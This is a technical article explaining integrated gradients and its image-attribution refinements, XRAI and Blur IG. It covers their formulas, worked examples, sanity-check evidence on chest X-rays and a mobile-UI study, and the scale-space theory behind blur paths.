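# XRAI, Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients: three refinements of image attribution

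## Integrated gradients and where it fails on images

XRAI, Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients explain the decisions of image classifiers. These classifiers are neural networks that take in a photograph as an array of pixel values and return a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". Google researchers published the three methods between 2019 and 2021. Each changes one part of an older Google method, integrated gradients (IG), to fix a defect that appears when IG is applied to photographs.

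An attribution is a signed score that measures how much one input feature, here a pixel, contributed to the model's output. The score is positive if the pixel raised the output for the class in question and negative if it lowered it. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over the image, which helps engineers check whether a classifier relies on the right part of the picture. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case in which a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

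Photographs have no known correct attribution scores to compare against. As Wang and colleagues point out, there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many divisions fit. Attribution methods are also hard to test by experiment. One could scramble the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the prediction collapses, but it may collapse only because the network was never trained on scrambled images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the data. They instead wrote down properties that any sound method should have and looked for a method that has them.

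### From gradients to integrated gradients

The natural starting point is the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. In a linear model, this rate is the pixel's coefficient, and multiplying it by the pixel's value gives exactly the pixel's contribution. Deep networks are not linear, and saturation affects their gradients. Once the evidence for a class is strong enough, the score levels off and further small changes have no effect on it.

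Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example in which f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, and only x could have caused the increase. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient at the input attributes none of the increase to x. Real classifiers behave in much the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) plotted the output of the Inception V4 network as a black image was gradually brightened into a photograph. The score for the correct class rose sharply while the image was still dark, then hardly changed.

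IG gets round saturation by collecting gradients over that whole journey. It needs a baseline, a supposedly uninformative image at which the journey starts, often all black. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and F for the model's score for the chosen class. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 to 1, and x′ + α(x − x′) is the image a fraction α of the way along the straight line from baseline to input. With a black baseline, this is the photograph at a fraction α of its brightness. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for pixel i at that intermediate image, and the integral averages it over the line. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the change in the pixel's value from baseline to input. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The change in x is 2, so x receives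 the full credit of ½ × 2 = 1.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced intermediate images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 images are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the change in the score, and to use more images if they do not.

IG attributions are relative to the baseline x′. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show how much the choice of baseline matters, using the model F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. From (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different starting point. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues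 recommend a baseline that contains no signal and on which the model's score is near zero. A near-zero score isn't enough by itself, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope until it scored zero for "elephant", and the microscope would then leave traces in the attributions. They chose a black image, but noted that an image of pure noise would also qualify.

### Other paths, and what the axioms leave open

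The straight line is only one way to get from baseline to input. Let γ(α) be any smooth path of images with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The attribution along that path is

PathIGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ(α) × ∂γᵢ(α)/∂α dα

The second factor is the speed at which pixel i changes at that moment. On the straight line, this speed is constant at xᵢ − x′ᵢ for every pixel, so it can be taken outside the integral, which recovers the IG formula. Any method of this form is called a path method. Economists had used the same construction decades earlier to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants.

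Sundararajan and colleagues judge such methods by these axioms:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity (a): if input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the model's output does not depend gets zero.
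- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

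The raw gradient fails sensitivity (a), as the saturated example shows. Completeness holds for every path method. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the path is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the speed at which that pixel changes. Integrating that rate from start to finish gives F(x) − F(x′), whichever path is taken.

The total therefore depends only on the endpoints, but each variable's share also depends on the path between them. For example, the function F(x, y) = x²y rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Its partial derivatives are 2xy with respect to x and x² with respect to y.

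| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, x = y = α | ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = 2/3 | ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3 |
| y moves first, then x | ∫₀¹ 2x dx = 1, since y is already 1 | 0, since x² = 0 while y moves |
| x moves first, then y | 0, since 2xy = 0 while x moves | ∫₀¹ 1 dy = 1, since x is already 1 |

Each row sums to 1, so completeness does not rule any of them out, although they divide the credit between the variables differently. Symmetry rules out some paths, because the two variables play identical parts in the product xy and should receive equal credit. The straight line gives them ½ each, whereas a path that moves one variable first gives all the credit to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that only the straight line always preserves symmetry, but later authors have disputed its uniqueness. The axiom matters less for photographs,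 because it takes no account of where two pixels lie.

### Three complaints about the maps

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any pixel that equals the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel scores exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a black beetle on which IG leaves the middle of the insect blank and highlights the bright ground around it. The Distill article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports the same result for the black parts of a killer whale. Using another single colour only moves the problem to objects of that colour. A score of zero is justified only where the baseline value means that a feature is absent, but a black pixel in a photograph can be part of the object. The Distill article compares this to a medical model whose baseline sets blood sugar to zero.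 IG would give no weight to a patient's reading of zero, even though it would be life-threatening. XRAI addresses the problem by combining a black baseline with a white one.

IG maps often have scattered high scores on pixels with no visible connection to the class. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) first show a house finch whose map highlights the bird but also scattered pixels around it. They attribute part of this noise to large gradients on irrelevant pixels, which IG accumulates along its straight-line path and which don't cancel out.

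Two small simulations show how the path can distort a score. In the XRAI paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues built artificial "images" of two pixels, with a model output that peaks sharply when both pixels equal 127 and takes random lower values elsewhere. At the peak both pixels matter equally, since a small change in either one makes the output drop sharply. But in some runs IG gave one of them a score of zero, depending on the random values far from the peak. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, moved a bump in a two-variable function around a circle and recorded the attributions at a fixed point some distance away. The attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. Both results are consistent with IG's six axioms, because IG divides up the whole change in output from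 the baseline to the input. The axioms don't guarantee that the scores show what matters near the photograph itself.

Some of the speckle may not be error, because a network can use the background as evidence. In one of the 2017 examples, IG highlights the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, and the network may well have learned that such butterflies sit on leaves. A clean map is easier to read, but it doesn't necessarily describe the model better.

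An attribution method alters the image and credits the change in score to whatever the alteration removed. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, the paper that introduced Blur IG, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) object that an alteration can also add something. The score may then change because the network has detected a new pattern, and the map will mark a feature that was never in the picture. In their example, IG is run on a picture of a starfish from a baseline of random noise, and it marks spots away from the animal. By their analysis, fading to black is less harmful because it creates no new peaks or dips in brightness, as mixing in noise does, although it can deepen existing dips. However, a noise baseline is one of the obvious ways to stop black pixels from scoring zero, so fixing the beetle problem this way can introduce false features. Averaging over several noise images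 reduces the effect but takes more computation.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the straight-line path is often a poor choice for images because structure and fine-grained noise may affect a model's gradients differently at different scales.

### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

Two other methods appear in nearly every comparison with IG and its descendants. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced one of them, Grad-CAM, which works inside the network and needs no baseline. It uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in each map to get that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. In VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 × 14 grid,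 which the user enlarges to cover the photograph. This map separates a cat from a dog in the same picture very well, but it is too coarse to show fine detail, and Selvaraju and colleagues concede that it does not show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues tracked the gradient at one pixel while changing an image too slightly for the eye to notice, and found that it varied widely. A local average should therefore mean more than any single value. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best, with little visible gain beyond 50 copies. The method can also be combined with IG. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues judged the results by eye on 200 images, and they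 acknowledged that the original speckle might accurately show how the network decides.

### The three papers and their shared code

XRAI (June 2019) keeps IG's straight-line path and adds up the pixel scores over regions of the image. Blur IG (April 2020) replaces the straight line with a path from a blurred image to the sharp one. Guided IG (June 2021) uses a path that also depends on the model being explained.

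The three methods come from overlapping groups. Andrei Kapishnikov, Tolga Bolukbasi and Michael Terry worked on both XRAI and Guided IG, and Subhashini Venugopalan worked on both Blur IG and Guided IG. Mukund Sundararajan co-wrote the original IG paper and the Blur IG paper, and Fernanda Viégas contributed to SmoothGrad before XRAI. Each group therefore had firsthand knowledge of earlier methods, and the first comparisons between the methods came from people with an interest in the results.

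All three papers direct readers to the same open-source code, the *Saliency Library* from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR). The code index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to June 2017, the month of the SmoothGrad paper. The library works with any machine-learning framework and also contains IG, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, so a user can compare the methods on one model. It also includes the performance information curve, a scoring test from the XRAI paper that restores the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image and tracks how much the classifier's performance recovers.

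## XRAI: ranking image regions by their summed attribution

XRAI computes IG attributions for every pixel, divides the image into segments, and ranks the segments by how much attribution they contain for their size. A segment is a connected region of similar colour, which a standard image-processing algorithm finds without using the classifier. Kapishnikov and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2019. The name stands for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals", according to *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, Google Cloud's documentation for a commercial service that includes XRAI.

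### Why a single pixel's score is unreliable

The argument for scoring regions starts from a two-pixel simulation in which IG sometimes gives an important pixel a score of zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues vary each pixel's brightness from 0 to 255 and lay a 20 × 20 grid over the possible combinations. The model's output is 1.0 at the point (127, 127) and a random number between 0 and 0.5 at every other grid point. Interpolation turns these values into a smooth surface, and the image to be explained is at its peak. An output below 0.5 counts as a negative prediction, so moving either pixel to the next grid value reverses the classification.

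They then set a minimum condition for attribution methods, Perturbation-ε. Suppose that setting pixel i to zero, with all other pixels fixed, changes the output by Δy. The method satisfies the condition if

attr(xᵢ) ≥ ε × Δy

for a chosen ε above 0 and no greater than 1. The inequality makes sense for pixels whose removal lowers the output, with Δy as the size of the drop. An older and stricter condition, Sensitivity-1, requires the attribution to equal Δy exactly. Perturbation-ε asks only for some fraction of it. With a very small ε, it asks little more than that a pixel that matters should not score zero. In the simulation, setting either pixel to zero cuts the output by at least half, so both should receive a positive score.

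Kapishnikov and colleagues generate many of these random surfaces and compute the attributions on each. A method fails the test if either pixel's attribution is zero or close to it on any surface. The raw gradient fails because the surface is flat at the top of the peak.

IG's zeros come from its path, which runs diagonally from a black baseline at (0, 0) to (127, 127). Along this path, IG adds up the surface's slope in the x₁ direction to get the attribution for x₁, and its slope in the x₂ direction to get the attribution for x₂. Most of the path is far from the peak, where the surface is random. If the surface there slopes downwards in the x₁ direction, the negative contributions can cancel the positive ones from near the peak, leaving x₁ with zero attribution. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that in a real network, a different random initialisation or learning rate could change the surface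 far from the peak without changing how the network treats the image itself.

The sum of the two scores doesn't depend on the surface between the baseline and the peak. By completeness, it equals the output at the peak minus the output at the baseline. Here that is 1 minus the baseline's output, which puts the sum between 0.5 and 1, although the XRAI paper gives it as always 1.0. If the baseline's output is 0.3, the two scores sum to 0.7. IG might split that into 0.35 and 0.35 on one surface and into 0 and 0.7 on another, but a region containing both pixels scores 0.7 either way.

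This argument is weaker for photographs. The region in the simulation is the whole image, and completeness fixes only the total over all the pixels. When a photograph is divided into regions, the path can shift attribution from one region to another, just as it can between two pixels. The claim that regions are more reliable therefore rests on observation. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that IG scores were steadier when summed over areas large enough to cover an object. In their picture of a balloon, some areas away from the balloon have high scores at individual pixels, but the scores in each of those areas sum to nearly zero, so the areas drop out of the XRAI map.

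### From pixel scores to ranked regions

XRAI runs IG from a black baseline and from a white one and averages the results, so that dark objects like the beetle no longer score zero. IG weights each pixel by its distance from the baseline. On a brightness range from 0 to 1, a pixel of value x has a weight of x for the black baseline and 1 − x for the white one, so the two weights always add up to 1. A black pixel, for example, has a weight of 0 for the black baseline and 1 for the white one.

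Pixels with equal total weight can still get different scores, because the gradients differ from pixel to pixel and between the two paths. The equal weighting only prevents pixels from scoring low because their colour matches that of a single baseline. On the beetle, the combined map marks both dark and bright pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues decided against using several random baselines, partly because the map would then change from run to run. Two baselines also take half as much computation as four random ones.

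Separately, XRAI divides the image into segments with Felzenszwalb's method, which treats the pixels as a network of neighbours and merges those of similar colour. The result depends on a setting that mainly controls segment size. Kapishnikov and colleagues run the method six times, with the setting at 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1200, so that the map doesn't depend on a single choice. Each run covers the whole image, so the combined segments form about six overlapping layers, ranging from small patches to large areas. A bird's eye, head and body can each be a candidate region.

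XRAI then discards segments smaller than 20 pixels and expands the rest by 5 pixels in every direction. Segment borders usually run along visible edges, where IG often gives high scores to pixels on both sides. The expansion keeps both sides of a thin edge in the same segment.

XRAI then builds up a mask, which is the set of pixels selected so far:

1. Start with an empty mask M.
2. For each remaining segment s, add up the attributions of its pixels that are not yet in M and divide by the number of those pixels.
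3. Add the segment with the highest result to M and remove it from the pool.
4. Repeat until M covers the image or the pool is empty.

With Aᵢ for the attribution of pixel i and s∖M for the part of s outside the mask, the quantity in step 2 is

gain(s) = Σ Aᵢ / area(s∖M), with the sum over the pixels i in s∖M.

XRAI ranks segments by the order in which they enter the mask. A user can stop at any share of the image area to see the most important part. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3 per cent covers one bird and the top 10 per cent covers both. In an image of a leopard, the face ranks ahead of the body and is enough for the classifier to identify the animal correctly.

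To see how the ranking works, suppose segment A has a total attribution of 0.6 and an area of 2,000 pixels. Segment B contains A and has a total of 0.8 and an area of 4,000 pixels. Segment C lies elsewhere and has a total of −0.1 and an area of 3,000 pixels.

| Step | Attribution per unit of new area | Added to the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 0.6 / 20 = 0.030; B: 0.8 / 40 = 0.020; C: −0.1 / 30 ≈ −0.003 | A |
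| 2 | Rest of B: 0.2 / 20 = 0.010; C: ≈ −0.003 | Rest of B |
| 3 | C: ≈ −0.003 | C |

XRAI ranks segments by attribution per area, so it adds A first even though B has the largest total. Without the division by area, the largest segments would tend to rank first because they contain more pixels. Once A is in the mask, XRAI scores B only on the pixels it would add, which contribute an attribution of 0.2 over an area of 20.

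The algorithm printed in the paper scores only the new part of each segment, as above, but according to a footnote, the reported results use the union of the segment and the existing mask. Read literally, this means choosing the segment that leaves the highest average attribution over everything selected so far. The order in the example stays the same, but it would change if there were also a small segment D with a total of 0 and an area of 5. After A, adding the rest of B would bring the average to 0.8 / 40 = 0.020, while adding D would bring it to 0.6 / 25 = 0.024. The union formula would therefore take D before the rest of B, even though D contains no net evidence, because a small segment dilutes the average less. The printed formula would take B first. Kapishnikov and colleagues note in the footnote that scoring only the new part can give better results, and they refer readers to the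 code in PAIR's Saliency Library.

XRAI is also slow. In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues timed several region-based methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same graphics processor. XRAI took about 31 seconds per image, while Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds. That difference matters little for a single photograph, but it led Hartley and colleagues to leave XRAI out of an experiment that needed maps for whole datasets.

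### Evidence against the predicted class

Summing attributions also lets XRAI separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Kapishnikov and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, explained for the class "cat". A map of raw gradients highlights both animals, because the classifier's final layer turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Changing the dog's pixels alters the probability of "dog" and with it the probability of "cat". The user can't tell from the size of the gradient alone which animal supports the prediction.

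IG gives individual pixels on each animal a mix of positive and negative scores. But the scores add up to a positive number inside a box around the cat and a negative number inside a box around the dog. XRAI therefore ranks the cat's segments early and the dog's late.

Kapishnikov and colleagues explain the negative total by imagining the picture built up in stages. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the probability of "cat" from about 0 to 1.0. Adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so the dog should receive −0.4. A background that changes nothing should receive about 0. This example is a useful guide to the signs, but IG brightens or darkens the whole image together instead of adding objects one at a time. Completeness guarantees only that the attributions sum to the overall change of about 0.6. Only a path that revealed the cat first would give exactly 1.0 to the cat and −0.4 to the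 dog.

Cancellation can also make XRAI underrate important segments. If a segment contains strong evidence for the class and equally strong evidence against it, the attributions sum to nearly zero. The segment then ranks alongside an empty patch of background, even though the model relies on it heavily. Smaller segments in the pool can sometimes separate the two kinds of evidence, but only if a colour boundary runs between them.

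### How much the regions depend on the model

The shapes in an XRAI map come from segmenting the photograph, and the classifier affects only their order. Xu and colleagues, who introduced Blur IG, object that the segmentation is "oblivious to the model". In their view, XRAI maps look more coherent on everyday photographs but are less faithful to the model's behaviour. They were promoting a rival method, though they also point out that segmentation could be combined with any pixel scores, including those of Blur IG.

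Suppose a network recognises a dog by a small patch of fur texture inside a large brown segment. XRAI spreads the patch's score over the whole segment, so the map highlights a shape that the network never used as a unit. Overlapping segments of different sizes reduce the problem, but none of the six segmentations will isolate the patch if its colour matches its surroundings. A map that follows the dog's outline will still look convincing and do well on tests that compare it with a human-drawn outline.

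Hartley and colleagues tested whether segments that reflect the model would do better. Their method, SWAG, averages a type of gradient over segments, so they could keep the gradients the same and change only the segments, which they based on colour, on gradients, or on both. They then deleted pixels from the most to the least important and tracked the classifier's confidence. A smaller area under this curve means that the map better identified the pixels the classifier relied on. With the VGG16 network on ImageNet, the area was 0.073 for gradient segments, 0.084 for the combination, 0.092 for colour segments and 0.105 for XRAI. The same change of segments also improved LIME, an unrelated method that hides segments and measures how the prediction changes.

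These results support Xu and colleagues, but a second test weakens that support. Confidence might have fallen only because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network, so Hartley and colleagues also retrained it after each round of deletion, on one dataset of birds and one of dogs. With retraining, gradient segments lost their advantage. On birds they scored 0.179 and colour segments 0.173, where lower is again better, and the pattern on dogs was the same. Segments based on the model seem to capture the pixels a particular network uses, but not necessarily all the pixels that carry information about the class.

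Kapishnikov and colleagues had already defended XRAI with a different kind of evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had proposed two checks on whether a map depends on the model. One compares a trained network's map with the map from a network of the same design with random weights. The other compares it with the map from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. If the maps hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used methods failed, and that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures resembling many saliency maps.

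Kapishnikov and colleagues defend XRAI in two ways. They cite an earlier analysis that found no correlation between IG's attributions for random and trained networks, and they reason that XRAI must depend on the model because it takes its scores from IG. They also show maps for a network that classifies handwritten digits. With correct labels, the high scores fall on the strokes of the digit, and with random labels they scatter across the image. But these maps come from IG with black and white baselines, so they don't test XRAI's own later step of adding up the scores over fixed segments. Two quite different sets of pixel scores can produce similar XRAI maps, since both fill the same shapes.

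A group at Massachusetts General Hospital tested XRAI on chest X-rays. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied both checks to a pneumonia classifier. Randomizing the weights or labels greatly degraded Grad-CAM's maps but did not significantly change XRAI's. Their larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), tested eight methods on two datasets, one of pneumonia and one of collapsed lungs. They replaced the network's weights with random ones layer by layer, from output to input, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. A method passed if its original and new maps were less similar than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays. XRAI and plain IG failed on both datasets, while Grad-CAM passed on both.

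In the same study, XRAI was the best of the eight methods at locating the abnormalities that radiologists had marked. It was also the most repeatable, meaning that its maps were the most similar between two networks trained separately on the same data. Its repeatability score on pneumonia was 0.836, where 1 means identical maps. The failed check suggests that some of this repeatability could come from the segments, because if they supply much of the map, two networks will produce similar maps whether or not they classify the image in the same way.

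Despite failing the test, XRAI located abnormalities better with the trained network than with the random one on both datasets, so the training did affect its maps. The pass mark is also hard for a region-based method to meet, because the similarity measure rewards shared structure, and maps before and after randomisation have the same segments while maps of two different X-rays do not. This is a reason not to read the result as proof that XRAI ignores the model, but the shared structure is also essentially the problem Xu and colleagues raised.

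Chest X-rays are also an unfavourable case. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* advises against XRAI for low-contrast images of a single shade, such as X-rays, and recommends it for natural, higher-contrast photographs with several objects. Segmentation by colour needs colour differences. The results of randomisation checks also vary with the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports experiments on specially built tasks, such as images with two objects of which only one determines the label. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks, which gave no reason to prefer either. So neither XRAI's failure on X-rays nor the digit maps establish whether it would pass on photographs of animals. The safest use of an XRAI map is to treat the order of the regions as information about the model and their outlines as information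 about the picture.

### XRAI on mobile app screens

In one application, the researchers replaced the colour segments altogether. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (Schoop, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to predict whether people would think that an element of an app's screen, such as a button or an icon, responds to a tap. Designers normally find this out through user studies. To provide the training data, crowdworkers judged 18,667 elements on 3,218 Android screens, with five people rating each element. The network takes in the screenshot and a marker for the element, and returns a probability that people will see it as tappable.

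Schoop and colleagues used XRAI to show which parts of the screen influenced each prediction. Where possible, their segments were the rectangles that the app defines for its buttons, text fields and images. This made the maps less noisy and gave each score to an element that a designer could move or restyle. But the rectangles still don't come from the model, and they can be too coarse. On one login screen, the map didn't distinguish a picture from the login card around it, possibly because the app defined both as a single element.

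Some of the maps were informative and others were puzzling. The network rated a "Dismiss" button 99 per cent likely to look tappable, and XRAI mostly highlighted the button itself. Schoop and colleagues inferred that the network had learned to recognise a standard button style without relying much on its surroundings. The network rated a share price in a finance app 36 per cent likely to look tappable, and XRAI highlighted the price but also an icon and the text of a navigation tab. They called the tab's high attribution score an anomaly and could only guess at its cause.

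They then showed six screens to professional designers at a large technology company and analysed written feedback from 13 of them, who had 11 years of experience on average. Most found the predictions accurate, but only two called the heat maps useful, and four found them confusing or wanted better instructions. One said the maps did not resemble their own way of judging a design. Another wanted to know why the highlighted elements mattered, which XRAI doesn't show because it only ranks regions by their contribution.

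The map shows which parts of the screen influenced the prediction for one selected element. Schoop and colleagues warn against misreading it as a guide to which parts of the screen are tappable, with the brightest parts the most tappable. A label beside a button may be bright because it makes the button look tappable, even if the label itself doesn't look tappable. In that case, if a designer removed the label, the network would probably no longer classify the button as tappable. Selecting a different element on the same screen produces a different map.

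They also caution against comparing XRAI values between screens. The underlying IG scores for an image add up to the change in the model's output for that image, which varies between screens. XRAI then divides by area, so its values no longer add up to that change. Each map also shows its own most influential regions in red and its least influential in blue, so a red region can have a weak effect on the output for one screen and a strong effect for another.

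## Blur integrated gradients: from a blurred image to a sharp one

Unlike XRAI, Blur IG changes the path. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it gradually, adding up the model's gradients along the way. In a photograph of a dog, the dog's outline appears well before the texture of its fur, whereas the two brighten together on a path that starts from a black image.

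Xu and colleagues chose blurring because a single pixel contains almost no useful information for a network. The useful information is in edges, textures and shapes, which blurring removes roughly from the smallest to the largest. They argue that the method can therefore show the scale at which a network recognises an object. They also claim that it adds no false features and needs no baseline.

### The blur path and its integral

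Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. Write z(x, y) for the photograph's value at position (x, y). The letter α now stands for the scale, so a larger α means more blur. The blurred image is

L(x, y, α) = Σₘ Σₙ (1/πα) e^(−(m² + n²)/α) × z(x − m, y − n)

where m and n count the columns and rows between the pixel and each of its neighbours. The paper prints x² + y² in the exponent, but the weights have to depend on the distance to the neighbour. As α shrinks to 0, L becomes the original photograph.

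Blur IG applies the general path formula to these images:

BlurIG(x, y) = ∫ ∂F/∂L(x, y, α) × ∂L(x, y, α)/∂α dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

The first factor is the model's gradient at the blurred image, and the second is the rate at which the pixel changes with the blur. A pixel gets a high score if it changes as the image sharpens and the model's output rises in response.

A computer can't start from infinite blur, so the user picks a maximum scale αmax and divides the range into s equal steps, with αᵢ = i × αmax/s. The integral then becomes a Riemann sum, which adds up one product per step:

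BlurIG(x, y) ≈ −Σᵢ ∂F/∂L(x, y, αᵢ) × ∂L(x, y, αᵢ)/∂αᵢ × αmax/s

The sum has a minus sign because the path runs from large α to small. Xu and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every attribution. They advise making αmax large enough that the most blurred image contains no information. The scale at which a detail disappears depends on its contrast as well as its size, so a faint mark vanishes before a bold one of the same size.

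The paper also calls α the variance of the Gaussian, but the printed weights have a variance of α/2 along each axis. *Scale-Space for N-Dimensional Discrete Signals* (Lindeberg, 1994) gives the standard form, which in two dimensions is (1/2πt) e^(−(x² + y²)/2t) with variance t. Setting t = α/2 gives the formula above. The standard deviation σ, the usual measure of blur width, is therefore √(α/2). For α = 18, σ is 3 pixels, not the 4.2 pixels it would be if α were the variance.

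Because α grows with the square of σ, equal steps in α leave few samples near the sharp end of the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, tests Blur IG with a maximum blur of σ = 35 and 200 steps. With these settings, equal steps in α would put only one sampled image between σ = 0 and σ = 3, while equal steps in σ would put 17 there. The difference could matter a great deal for a class that the network recognises by fine detail.

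### Why each step picks out edges of one size

The rate ∂L/∂α has a simple form. Write G for the Gaussian weight (1/πα) e^(−r²/α) at distance r from the centre, and treat position as continuous. Differentiating with respect to the scale gives

∂G/∂α = G × (r²/α² − 1/α)

The Laplacian, written ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. It is negative at a bright peak and positive in a dark dip. For the Gaussian it comes to

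∇²G = G × (4r²/α² − 4/α)

which is four times the previous expression. Blurring only multiplies the photograph's pixels by these weights and adds them up, so the blurred image follows the same rule:

∂L/∂α = ¼ ∇²L

This is the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads through a metal plate. Here, brightness spreads from peaks to their surroundings and into dips. The factor ¼ is correct for a variance of α/2. A variance of α would require ½, so a programmer who took the word "variance" literally and used α, but kept the ¼, would halve every attribution.

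Substituting this into the integral gives the second form of Blur IG:

BlurIG = ¼ ∫ ∂F/∂L × (∇²G ∗ z) dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

The star means that the weights ∇²G slide over the photograph, just as the blur's weights do. These weights are the Laplacian of Gaussian, a long-established edge detector. They are negative in the centre and positive in a ring around it, so the result measures how much each spot differs from its surroundings.

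The centre and the ring cancel out over an area of uniform brightness, and almost cancel out over very gradual shading. Detail much finer than the kernel averages out. The response is strongest for patterns that repeat about every 4.4σ pixels, which is about 13 pixels at σ = 3 and 27 at σ = 6. Each step of the path therefore multiplies the model's gradient by a map of the edges in one range of sizes. In a photograph of a jackfruit, Xu and colleagues found that the coarse steps highlighted the stem and the overall shape, while the fine steps highlighted the spiky skin.

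### What blurring can add to an image

The claim that blurring adds no false features comes from scale-space theory, which studies an image together with all its blurred versions. It starts from the observation that things exist only over a limited range of scales. *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals* (Lindeberg, 1990) gives the example of a tree branch, a concept that makes sense from a few centimetres to a few metres, but not at the scale of molecules or the forest.

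The theory's causality axiom requires that, as the blur increases, no local maximum gets brighter and no local minimum gets darker. Gaussian blur meets this condition because it follows the diffusion equation, in which brightness changes in proportion to the Laplacian. At a local maximum, the Laplacian is zero or negative, so the brightness there can't rise.

Other kinds of averaging can break the rule. Lindeberg gives the example of a row of values 2, −3, 2, with zeros on both sides. Averaging each value equally with its two neighbours gives 0.67, −0.33, 0.33, −0.33, 0.67, which turns the dip in the middle into a small peak. Using the weights (¼, ½, ¼) instead gives 0.5, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25, 0.5, which preserves the dip.

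Lindeberg proved that, for continuous one-dimensional signals, only the Gaussian family of blurs is symmetric, makes two successive blurs equal to one blur of their combined variance, and never increases the number of peaks and dips. Xu and colleagues use this theorem to single out the blur path, but they state it for photographs, which are two-dimensional and made of pixels.

In two dimensions, no blur can guarantee that the number of peaks never rises. Lindeberg describes a high hill and a lower one, joined by a narrow ridge that slopes steadily from the high top to the low one. The lower top isn't a local maximum, because the ridge climbs away from it. Blurring lowers the thin ridge much faster than the hills, so the lower top becomes a separate peak. The causality axiom still holds, since no existing peak gets higher, but it doesn't imply the stronger statement by Xu and colleagues that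 blurring can only destroy features. In Lindeberg's view, the problem is using the number of peaks to measure structure, because the ridge was a fine detail that ought to disappear first.

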